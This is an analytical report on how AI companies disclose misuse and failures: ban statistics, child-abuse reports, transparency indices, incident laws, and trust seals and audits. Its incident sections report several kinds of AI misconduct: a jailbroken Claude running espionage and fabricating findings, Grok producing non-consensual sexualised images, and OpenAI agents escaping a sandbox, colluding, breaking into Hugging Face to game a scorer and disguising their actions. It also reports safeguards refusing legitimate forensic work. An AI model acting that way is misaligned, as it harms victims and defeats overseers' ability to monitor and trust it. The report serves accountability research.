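| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
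|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

*离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, takes the latest total of banned accounts as proof that Anthropic bans people recklessly. It mentions someone who lost an account 15 minutes after signing up, before sending any messages. Another reader could take the same total as proof that Anthropic is vigilant, or that abuse of its products is rampant.

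The total number of bans doesn't show whether Claude resists abuse, partly because it mixes very different offences. In the edition for early 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans as a penalty for breaking its Usage Policy, which lists forbidden uses. Later editions also include bans for breaking its terms of service or its rules on which countries it supports. Someone who summarises a novel with Claude from an unsupported country can now be counted with someone who asked for ransomware, and Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason.

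The number of accounts must also have grown, but Anthropic doesn't publish that number alongside the bans. And one person can open hundreds of accounts, so a company that blocked bulk sign-ups would report fewer bans than one that let them through and closed the accounts an hour later.

The appeals also don't show how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic reversed 0.4% of its bans in early 2026, but people appealed only 3.5% of them. If the uncontested bans were wrong as often as the contested ones, Anthropic wrongly closed about 1.2 million accounts. If Anthropic judged the appeals correctly, the real number is probably lower, because people who run fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%, which suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people, or became more willing to admit them.

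### What 1,000 bans could mean

Three companies could each ban 1,000 accounts. The first might have a lot of abuse and catch little of it, the second might have less and catch nearly all of it, and the third might have rules so broad that most of the people it bans did nothing harmful.

| | Much abuse | Good detection | Loose rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Abusive accounts, including those missed** | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
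| **Share of banned accounts that were abusive** | 95% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Abusive accounts banned | 950 | 950 | 95 |
| Share of abusive accounts caught | 9.5% | 95% | 95% |

The two numbers in bold are enough to tell the companies apart, and the last two rows follow from them. A company can estimate the first by checking a random sample of all accounts active during the period, and the second by checking a random sample of its bans. The reviewers need a definition of abuse narrower than "anything that breaks our rules". Otherwise the third company would score 100% on the second number, because all its bans were correct under its own rules.

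Anthropic publishes neither number, but it gave investors a related one before it sold shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that customers flagged for breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in nine months, or 5% to 7% of revenue. This proportion is more useful than a bare total, but it covers only the customers Anthropic had identified. It also mixes dangerous uses with commercial breaches and doesn't show how much of those customers' activity broke any rule.

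OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no total for banned accounts. The company instead describes bans case by case. A February report, for example, covered romance scammers and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

### Reports of child abuse

American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports and Anthropic sent 15,079.

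Anthropic explains how it found most of its cases. In 12,614 of them, software matched a file with a known abuse image. A classifier that looks for new images found another 2,018. A further 193 concerned offences such as grooming and trafficking. These figures add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

At least 84% of the reports therefore concerned existing images that users had uploaded. These reports show that some of Anthropic's customers possess such images, but they provide almost no evidence about whether anyone can get Claude to help with abuse.

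OpenAI's figures on child exploitation reports show how much a trend can depend on the unit counted. TechStory gives 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content for the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces for the same period a year later. Reports rose 79-fold, while pieces of content rose 23-fold. OpenAI explains that it may file several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that the total includes follow-up reports. The WIRED article *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* notes that even the smaller rise may partly reflect changes in detection or in the criteria for reporting.

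Companies' counts of reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) are easier to check than their counts of bans, because NCMEC receives every report. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* draws on the reports it received that year, so NCMEC could contradict a company that misstated its total, but it can't know what the company failed to detect.

### Two published rates

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026) reports how often requests broke the company's election rules. In an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, about 0.51% of American conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% included requests that broke those rules.

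If that percentage applies to the whole sample, it comes from about five conversations. With so few, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 0.0006% to 0.005%. Even the top of that range is rare, so the estimate is still useful. But it counts forbidden requests whether or not the product complied, so a product that refused all five would have the same rate as one that helped with all five.

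A rate per conversation can also make organised abuse look trivial. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that government propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run networks of fake accounts. Such an operation might need only a few hundred conversations, many of which would look innocent on their own.

A year earlier, OpenAI had published estimates of how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. These are among the few rates that any AI company has published, though they concern people in danger rather than people attacking the product. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of suicidal planning or self-harm, another 0.15% of emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and 0.07% of psychosis or mania. With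 about 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

OpenAI called these rough estimates and said that the categories overlap, so the figures can't be added together. To make the estimates, it had to decide which conversations contained such signs, and when something is this rare, small error rates can change the result a lot. If the true share was 0.05%, and OpenAI found all of those people but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 others, its estimate would be about 0.15%. It would get the same estimate if the true share was 0.30% and it missed half of those people but had no false alarms.

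A weekly rate doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total could range from 1.2 million, if the same people were in crisis every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

Above all, the estimate doesn't show what ChatGPT replied. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) separately reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. Readers need the starting rate to judge that reduction, because an 80% cut could bring bad responses down from 50% to 10%, or from 1% to 0.2%.

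Few of the companies' figures have a denominator, a full method and an outside check:

| Figure | Latest value | Denominator | Method stated | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's banned accounts | 11.4 million | none | possible grounds, no breakdown | none reported |
| Anthropic's reversed bans | 42,000 | 398,000 appeals | no | none reported |
| Anthropic's reports to NCMEC | 15,079 | none | split by means of detection | NCMEC receives them |
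| OpenAI's reports to NCMEC | 126,597 | none | rules for counting | NCMEC receives them |
| Anthropic's election violations | about 0.002% | conversations | sample size and period | none reported |
| OpenAI's users with signs of suicidal planning | about 0.15% | weekly users | in part | none reported |

### Is disclosure getting better?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Anthropic lost five points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37.

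Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the 100 questions and added new companies, including xAI, which tied for last place with the image company Midjourney, both scoring 14. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share. The subjects companies revealed least about included how people use the models and what effects that use has.

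xAI sent the researchers no report, so they collected its public information themselves. They did the same for Anthropic, which still ended up in the middle group, so a refusal to take part can't fully explain a score as low as 14. The score doesn't mean that xAI has more abuse than its rivals. A company with reassuring figures has more reason to publish them, so silence counts slightly against it, but only slightly, because hardly any company publishes the figures that matter.

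A high score would not prove safety either. The index gave OpenAI a point for its bug bounty but did not give Anthropic one, although Anthropic has told the public far more about what its bounties found.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined 13 organisations and more than 150 documents. It found that the leading companies had made significant progress in sharing how people use their models and moderate progress in reporting incidents and rule-breaking. The rest of the field had made only limited progress on that reporting. Companies report child abuse material, but the public doesn't know how common other kinds of misuse are. The group also warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly have companies share information privately, which may help regulators but gives the public no information to judge.

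European law has made some figures easier to compare. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) both use the European Commission's standard templates. But OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT's search function, and Anthropic's covers only certain features of Claude, so neither describes misuse of the whole product.

Figures on user complaints also depend on whether the complaints system works. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test in which the campaign group posed as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin and reported harmful answers from ChatGPT. All the reports came from two conversations on one account, so the test is weak evidence of how often OpenAI ignores complaints in general. But outsiders can use this method to check one part of a company's enforcement without access to its data.

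### The Tech Coalition's framework

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that fights child sexual exploitation online, has advised companies on transparency reports since 2022. Its *Transparency reporting for generative AI* applies the group's voluntary framework to companies that build AI models. A report should have three parts, covering the company's policies, the systems that enforce them, and the outcomes. Under outcomes, every company should state how much abusive content it found and acted on, how many accounts it acted on, and how many reports it sent to the authorities.

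The framework also suggests figures that only an AI company could provide, such as how much abuse material it found in its training data and how many requests its product rejected. It recommends reporting figures from the company's own red teaming separately, which is sensible because otherwise a company that tested its product harder would appear to have more abusive customers.

All three compulsory figures count only the misuse the company caught. The framework is a reasonable guide to describing enforcement, but it would need at least one estimate of what the company missed for a parent to learn whether the enforcement works.

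### Reasons for withholding figures

The Tech Coalition tells companies to leave out details that offenders could exploit, which is a good reason to withhold some figures. If a company revealed that it detects 90% of one kind of abuse and 20% of another, an offender would know which to try. The company could delay publishing such rates, or publish them only for broad groups of offences. The total number of accounts, or a breakdown of bans by reason, would be of little use to an offender.

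The coalition also wants companies to explain their figures so that people don't misinterpret them. OpenAI sent NCMEC more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic, but it may have more users or scan more files, so the totals alone don't show that ChatGPT attracts eight times as much abuse. Readers can already compare these totals because the companies publish them, and adding the numbers of users and scanned files would make the comparison fairer.

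Privacy is the weakest of the usual reasons for not publishing misuse figures. Partnership on AI found that companies running their own services can track how people use them without compromising privacy, and a percentage calculated from 250,000 conversations does not identify anyone. Small counts need more care, because if Anthropic broke down its 193 reports of grooming, trafficking and similar offences by country and month, some entries might identify a particular child.

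### A minimum useful report

A useful report on one kind of misuse could be very short. An invented company might write:

> People held 10 billion conversations with our product this half-year. Reviewers checked a random 500,000. In 50 of them, the user asked for help with fraud, and in 10 of those the product gave it.

A reader can work out from this that about one conversation in 10,000 involved a request for help with fraud, that the safeguards failed in roughly a fifth of those cases, and that the product helped with fraud about 200,000 times. She can also see that the last two figures are rough because they come from only ten failures. Unlike a count of bans, the number of failures would fall if the company improved its safeguards, even if just as many people kept asking.

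The company would have to add how its reviewers defined fraud, what share of its bans proved correct when rechecked, and whether anyone independent had reviewed a sample of the conversations. It would also have to say when its rules changed. Anthropic's new Usage Policy took effect on 12 November 2026, so its next half-yearly total will cover bans under two sets of rules. Anthropic says most of the changes only clarify the old policy, but the new one also covers abusive behaviour towards the company's models. Judging the same sample of conversations under both versions would show how much difference the change made.

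Even this report could not rule out the rarest and gravest misuse. If the reviewers found no requests for help with biological weapons among the 500,000 conversations, then by the rule of three the full 10 billion could still contain up to 60,000.

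## Disclosure of misuse and failures

A full account of one serious failure can teach a reader more than half-yearly totals that combine thousands of cases, because it can show what went wrong, how long it lasted and who noticed. Three such failures became public between November 2025 and July 2026, each in a different way. Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that the public had not heard about. Users of X exposed Grok's sexualised images of real people. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced a break-in without knowing that the intruders were OpenAI's agents.

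### Anthropic's espionage report

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. Two months later, its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had jailbroken Claude and used it against about 30 targets, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

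Some of the details are unflattering. Anthropic admits that the attackers avoided detection long enough to launch their campaign. It also says Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have stolen passwords that didn't work.

But Anthropic named no victims and gave no evidence for blaming China. It did not say how many accounts it had banned, or how long the group had been active before anyone noticed. It also left out technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations could have looked for in their own records. Security researchers complained that they could neither check the story nor use it to protect anyone. The complaint is fair, especially since Anthropic said it was publishing the case to help others strengthen their defences. Victims may want privacy, and investigators may want to hide what they know from the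 attackers, but neither reason explains why Anthropic withheld the number of accounts.

Readers also could not verify the speed of the attack. Anthropic's shorter summary first gave it as thousands of requests per second, and the next day the company changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The full report also gives a rate of several operations per second, but neither document includes the data needed to confirm it.

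The report is good evidence that determined attackers could get past Claude's safeguards in 2025, because Anthropic had little reason to invent a failure of its own product. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic is good at catching such attackers, since readers don't know how many it missed. The report also makes Claude look formidable, and in it Anthropic argues that the abilities the attackers used make Claude crucial for defence. Even if this account is true, it gives some benefit to a company that sells AI to security teams.

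Anthropic has kept publishing such cases. Malpedia, a reference site on malicious software, lists 37 code-named groups under the company's misuse report of September 2026. Like the number of bans, this count alone doesn't show whether abuse is growing.

### Grok's images of real people

The public learned of the espionage campaign only when Anthropic chose to disclose it. xAI had no such choice with Grok, because the chatbot posted its images publicly on X.

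Around the start of 2026, people began using a new Grok feature to make women and children in photographs appear undressed. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) describes a flood of complaints. Grok's account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", but a chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its maker has found or fixed.

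Because the images were public, outsiders could estimate how many there were. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate doesn't show how many of the three million depicted real people who had not consented. AI companies almost never publish such figures about themselves, and the group produced this one without help from xAI.

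On 9 January, the company limited image generation on X to paying users, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate Grok app still allowed it for free. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X announced measures on 14 January to stop Grok from undressing real people. According to a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis, X blocked sexualised images in Grok's public posts and added further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", but did not name them. The British regulator Ofcom called the announcement "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok.

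Nine journalists then checked whether Grok had changed. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how they asked it for sexualised pictures while warning it that the people shown did not consent. dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people* reports that the journalists, six men and three women, uploaded ordinary clothed photographs of themselves. From 14 to 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In a later round, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%), according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's products refused comparable requests.

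The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement. If Grok had not changed and each request had the same chance of success, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. The reporters may also have worded their requests differently in the second round.

The gap between Grok and its rivals is far more convincing evidence. Refusing a blunt request usually proves little, because most badly protected products would do the same. Yet Grok complied with such requests even after its owner had announced a fix, while three competitors refused.

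X's announcement mainly concerned public posts, and Grok fulfilled the requests in the private chatbot, so the announcement was not necessarily false. But anyone who read that X had stopped Grok from undressing people would have expected it to stop in private too. If the restrictions reduced the number of public images, they also made the remaining abuse harder for outsiders to count. xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly sent the stock reply "Legacy Media Lies".

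### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. The company did not know which model the agent ran on. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff had to use an open-weight model on their own computers instead.

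Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing their hacking ability with the usual cyber safeguards switched off when they escaped from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The break-in didn't involve misuse by a customer, so it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to get ChatGPT to attack somebody. It is more useful for testing how far readers can rely on a company's account of its own failure.

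In a brief first account, OpenAI said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on passing the test and had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions. It also said that its own security team had discovered the activity. A week later it added seven bullet points, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with the 23-page report that Hugging Face published alongside them.

On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a much fuller account that was less flattering to the company. Agents in training had left the first unauthorised message for other agents on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. One team at OpenAI noticed such behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or understand how significant it was. The alert that led OpenAI to the break-in came on 19 July, eight days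 after the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly.

So it was true that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity, but the July statement would have given readers far too high an opinion of the company's monitoring.

### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the evidence on its premises. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had six days and access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's longer account.

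METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Willison considered this scale to be the report's biggest revelation. OpenAI had already described the message boards at a security conference, but its original statement in July mentioned neither the boards nor how many agents took part.

The investigators also disputed the motive OpenAI first gave. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the test's answers, so they had little need to steal them. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's August account, which drew partly on METR's work, also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. This is more worrying than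 ordinary cheating because a company that relies on tests to decide whether a model is safe needs to know if its models try to manipulate those tests.

In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents successfully disguised some of their actions. The cases METR found were small experiments intended to fool the scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out subtler cases, so the records an investigator would use to reconstruct such an incident may be unreliable.

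OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how well the company had investigated and responded. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text.

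Other weaknesses came from the amount of material. The investigators could not read most of it themselves, so they used AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. They admit they could not be sure the agents' reports were truthful.

METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It stands by its conclusions, but says it depends on good relations with companies and that worries about discouraging them from inviting investigators affected some of its "judgment calls" in drafting and editing.

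More access improved the report. OpenAI originally offered two days, and for the first two visits the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They assumed "PHASEONE", a term the agents kept using, was a stage in a project. On the third visit, with over a thousand transcripts, they learned it was the name of an agent, usually the one that had organised much of the work. A company that granted only two days could have announced an independent investigation that missed one of the main organisers.

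OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the safeguards on OpenAI's released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR thought the cyber classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside its remit. The public therefore has OpenAI's claim and an informed guess from METR that partly supports it.

According to The Decoder, METR had called for broader inquiries that could take weeks or months, in which independent researchers would trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the company's remedies would work. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, praised the report but told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". OpenAI's August account gives part of the answer, but nobody independent has confirmed it.

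### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%.

The 55% rise in recorded incidents from 2024 to 2025 may mean that AI did more harm. But if people used AI twice as much in 2025, incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%. Better reporting could also explain the whole rise. If 4,660 incidents actually happened each year, the database would have recorded 5% of them in 2024 and just under 8% in 2025. Nobody knows the actual number, so the totals can't show which explanation is right.

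Incident counts are also hard to compare because an incident has no fixed size. Grok's three million images could count as one incident, and so could a single fake video of a politician. A database can also record the same affair several times. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) covers the retest by Reuters and has a summary labelled as AI-generated. If Reuters had not retested Grok, the monitor would have had one entry fewer, even though the product would have been just as badly protected.

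Incident databases are little use for ranking companies, because a company with no entries may have a safe product, have few users, or be good at hiding its failures. They are much better for finding out whether a kind of failure has ever happened, and whether a company later had to repeat a promise to fix something.

### Should an admission raise or lower trust?

A disclosed failure can be a good reason to trust a product less. Suppose that 30% of well-protected products and 90% of badly protected ones suffer a serious failure in a given year. If a company that reports every failure discloses one, a reader who was 50% confident that its product is well protected should now be only 25% confident. If a rival never reports failures, its silence gives her no information, so she should remain 50% confident in its product. This reasoning is correct, but if every customer followed it, companies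 would learn to keep quiet about failures.

How much an admission of failure should lower confidence in a product depends heavily on how rare failures are among good products. If 95% of well-protected products and 99% of badly protected ones fail at some point, an admission should lower someone's confidence that a product is well protected only from 50% to 49%. Jailbreaks are closer to this case, because skilled testers have found them in nearly every product. A company that has never admitted one has probably either missed it or hidden it.

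An admission can also raise trust in the company while lowering trust in the product. O'Neill counts honesty, competence and reliability as parts of trustworthiness, and a disclosure can be evidence for a company's honesty and against its competence. OpenAI's August account made its monitoring look worse, but including what its staff saw in May made the account more believable, because a company that only wanted to look good would have left that out.

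A company deserves more credit for a disclosure it could have avoided. Anthropic could probably have kept the espionage campaign out of the news. OpenAI had less choice, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the police. But OpenAI did identify itself within about a day of connecting its model to the attack, when Hugging Face still did not know whose model was responsible. xAI deserves little credit, because millions of people could already see what it acknowledged.

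Admitting a failure can also expose a company to government scrutiny and lawsuits. After OpenAI's disclosure, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that a group of states wanted answers. It said that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which the company says it never intended to do. California sued OpenAI in November, according to the Los Angeles Times. These consequences make a voluntary admission more credible, but they also discourage further admissions. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that as long as reporting is voluntary, open companies will face more scrutiny than uncooperative ones.

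On balance, when a company admits a problem promptly and in detail, readers should trust its other statements more and usually trust the product slightly less. They should trust both less if outsiders found the problem first and the company keeps changing its account under pressure, or if a retest shows that the promised repair did not work.

### What the law requires companies to report

If companies had to report every serious failure, honest ones would no longer be at a disadvantage. California, New York and the European Union have reporting rules for developers of the most capable models.

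| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | an office in the Department of Financial Services | the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
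| What the public gets | anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | no duty to publish reports |

In both California and New York, a company has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal research site. New York's 72-hour deadline starts once a company has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

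The deadlines matter less than the definition of a "critical safety incident", which Arnold and Llerena say is identical in California, New York and Illinois. The New York State Senate's text of the bill gives four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's files, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
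- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A catastrophic risk is one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes control. The California State Assembly describes the same categories for SB 53.

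Companies therefore don't have to report ordinary misuse, such as a customer using a chatbot to defraud pensioners. They wouldn't have to report millions of sexualised images either, because those are not on the list. The espionage campaign came before any of these laws took effect, but a company would probably not have to report a similar one today, because people supervised the attack and Anthropic reported nothing close to a billion dollars in damage.

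The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. Nobody died or was hurt, so only the rule about deception could apply. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception by the models.

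Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR later found that some had falsified their records, which strengthens the argument that they used deception. OpenAI could still reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and that the incident did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. Either way, a company that has just had an incident could spend the 15 days debating whether it must report the incident.

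The European definition is broader. It includes serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Misuse can count if its consequences are serious enough, and sexualised images of real people might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights. Under the voluntary code, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. This requirement might have covered the attack on Hugging Face, although the rules are for models on the European market and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. The European Commission used a different law for Grok, opening an investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

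Even when an incident qualifies, the public may never learn anything useful about it. A report to California or New York need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved a model in internal use. Neither state's freedom of information law gives the public a right to see the report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page invites members of the public to submit their own reports, which are also confidential. The yearly summaries will be anonymous, so a customer could learn that some developer had lost control of a model, but not whether that developer makes the product she uses.

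Companies may report more frankly if their reports stay confidential, and publishing some details would help attackers. Arnold and Llerena accept these reasons for confidentiality but want a much lower threshold for basic reports, stronger powers for officials to demand details, and more sharing with the public where it is safe. They point out that outside experts, many of them at rival companies and universities, quickly raised important questions about the Hugging Face attack because the facts were public.

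The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53. A modest change would be to publish, once the danger has passed, the company's name and the dates when the failure began, was noticed and ended. In OpenAI's case, the public would have learned from those dates in July that the first warning signs had appeared in May.

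## Seals and independent audits

Much of the evidence that would help a customer judge an AI product, such as working attacks and monitoring records, has to stay confidential. A trusted outsider could examine this material in private and publish a short verdict. Websites tried a simple version of this in the late 1990s by displaying privacy seals. The best-known seal, TRUSTe's, ended up on sites that were worse than average.

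### TRUSTe's seal

TRUSTe let websites display its seal if they met its rules on personal data and paid a fee of up to $7,999 a year. eBay put the seal on its registration page, and Microsoft put it next to its privacy policy.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each sign-up form a different email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed any programs the sites offered to look for spyware. Edelman also looked at BBBOnLine, a rival seal with stricter checks.

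| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

An untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have TRUSTe's seal. A visitor who was 50% confident that a site was trustworthy should therefore have dropped to 31% after seeing the seal.

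TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. But applicants can improve and still be worse than sites that never applied. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not forbid, such as sending people hundreds of emails a week. Edelman replies that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good behaviour, whatever its rules say. Sites with sign-up forms or downloads have more ways to fail, but TRUSTe's sites still did worse when he compared only those sites. A separate concern is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

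In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the yearly checks it promised. The FTC also accused TRUSTe of letting clients describe TRUSTe as a non-profit after it became a business in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The seal looked the same whether or not TRUSTe had done that year's check, so visitors could not have noticed a missed one.

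### Why weak sellers want a cheap seal

Economists call this problem *adverse selection*, which here means that an offer attracts the people it should keep out. Suppose a seal costs $8,000 a year and involves little checking. A shop that customers already trust might gain only $5,000 from the seal and decline it, while a dubious shop that most people would otherwise avoid might gain $50,000 and pay for it. A strict check prevents this because the dubious shop would have to reform to get the seal.

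A seal can keep a good reputation for years after it stops deserving one. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 turned out to be untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006 did. Edelman judged all of them by their behaviour at the time of his study, so the comparison assumes that their behaviour had not changed much. He suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a reputation that later, worse members could exploit.

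BBBOnLine's stricter seal seems to have worked better, though the evidence is thin. If its members had been no better than average, a group of 287 sites would still have included three or fewer bad ones about 7% of the time. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates. It had a backlog of applications and eventually stopped accepting new ones.

Even without SiteAdvisor's data, visitors had reason to be suspicious of TRUSTe. It had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. A pass is weak evidence when the certifier almost never fails anyone. TRUSTe's own terms also forbade users to rely on its certifications.

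### A proposal for auditing AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed much more thorough audits for the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them. Auditors would read internal test results, incident reports and records of decisions, interview staff, and test versions of a model without its safeguards. To protect secrets, they might work on the company's premises or on computers it monitors. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count that against it.

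An audit can still be superficial, so Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance:

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
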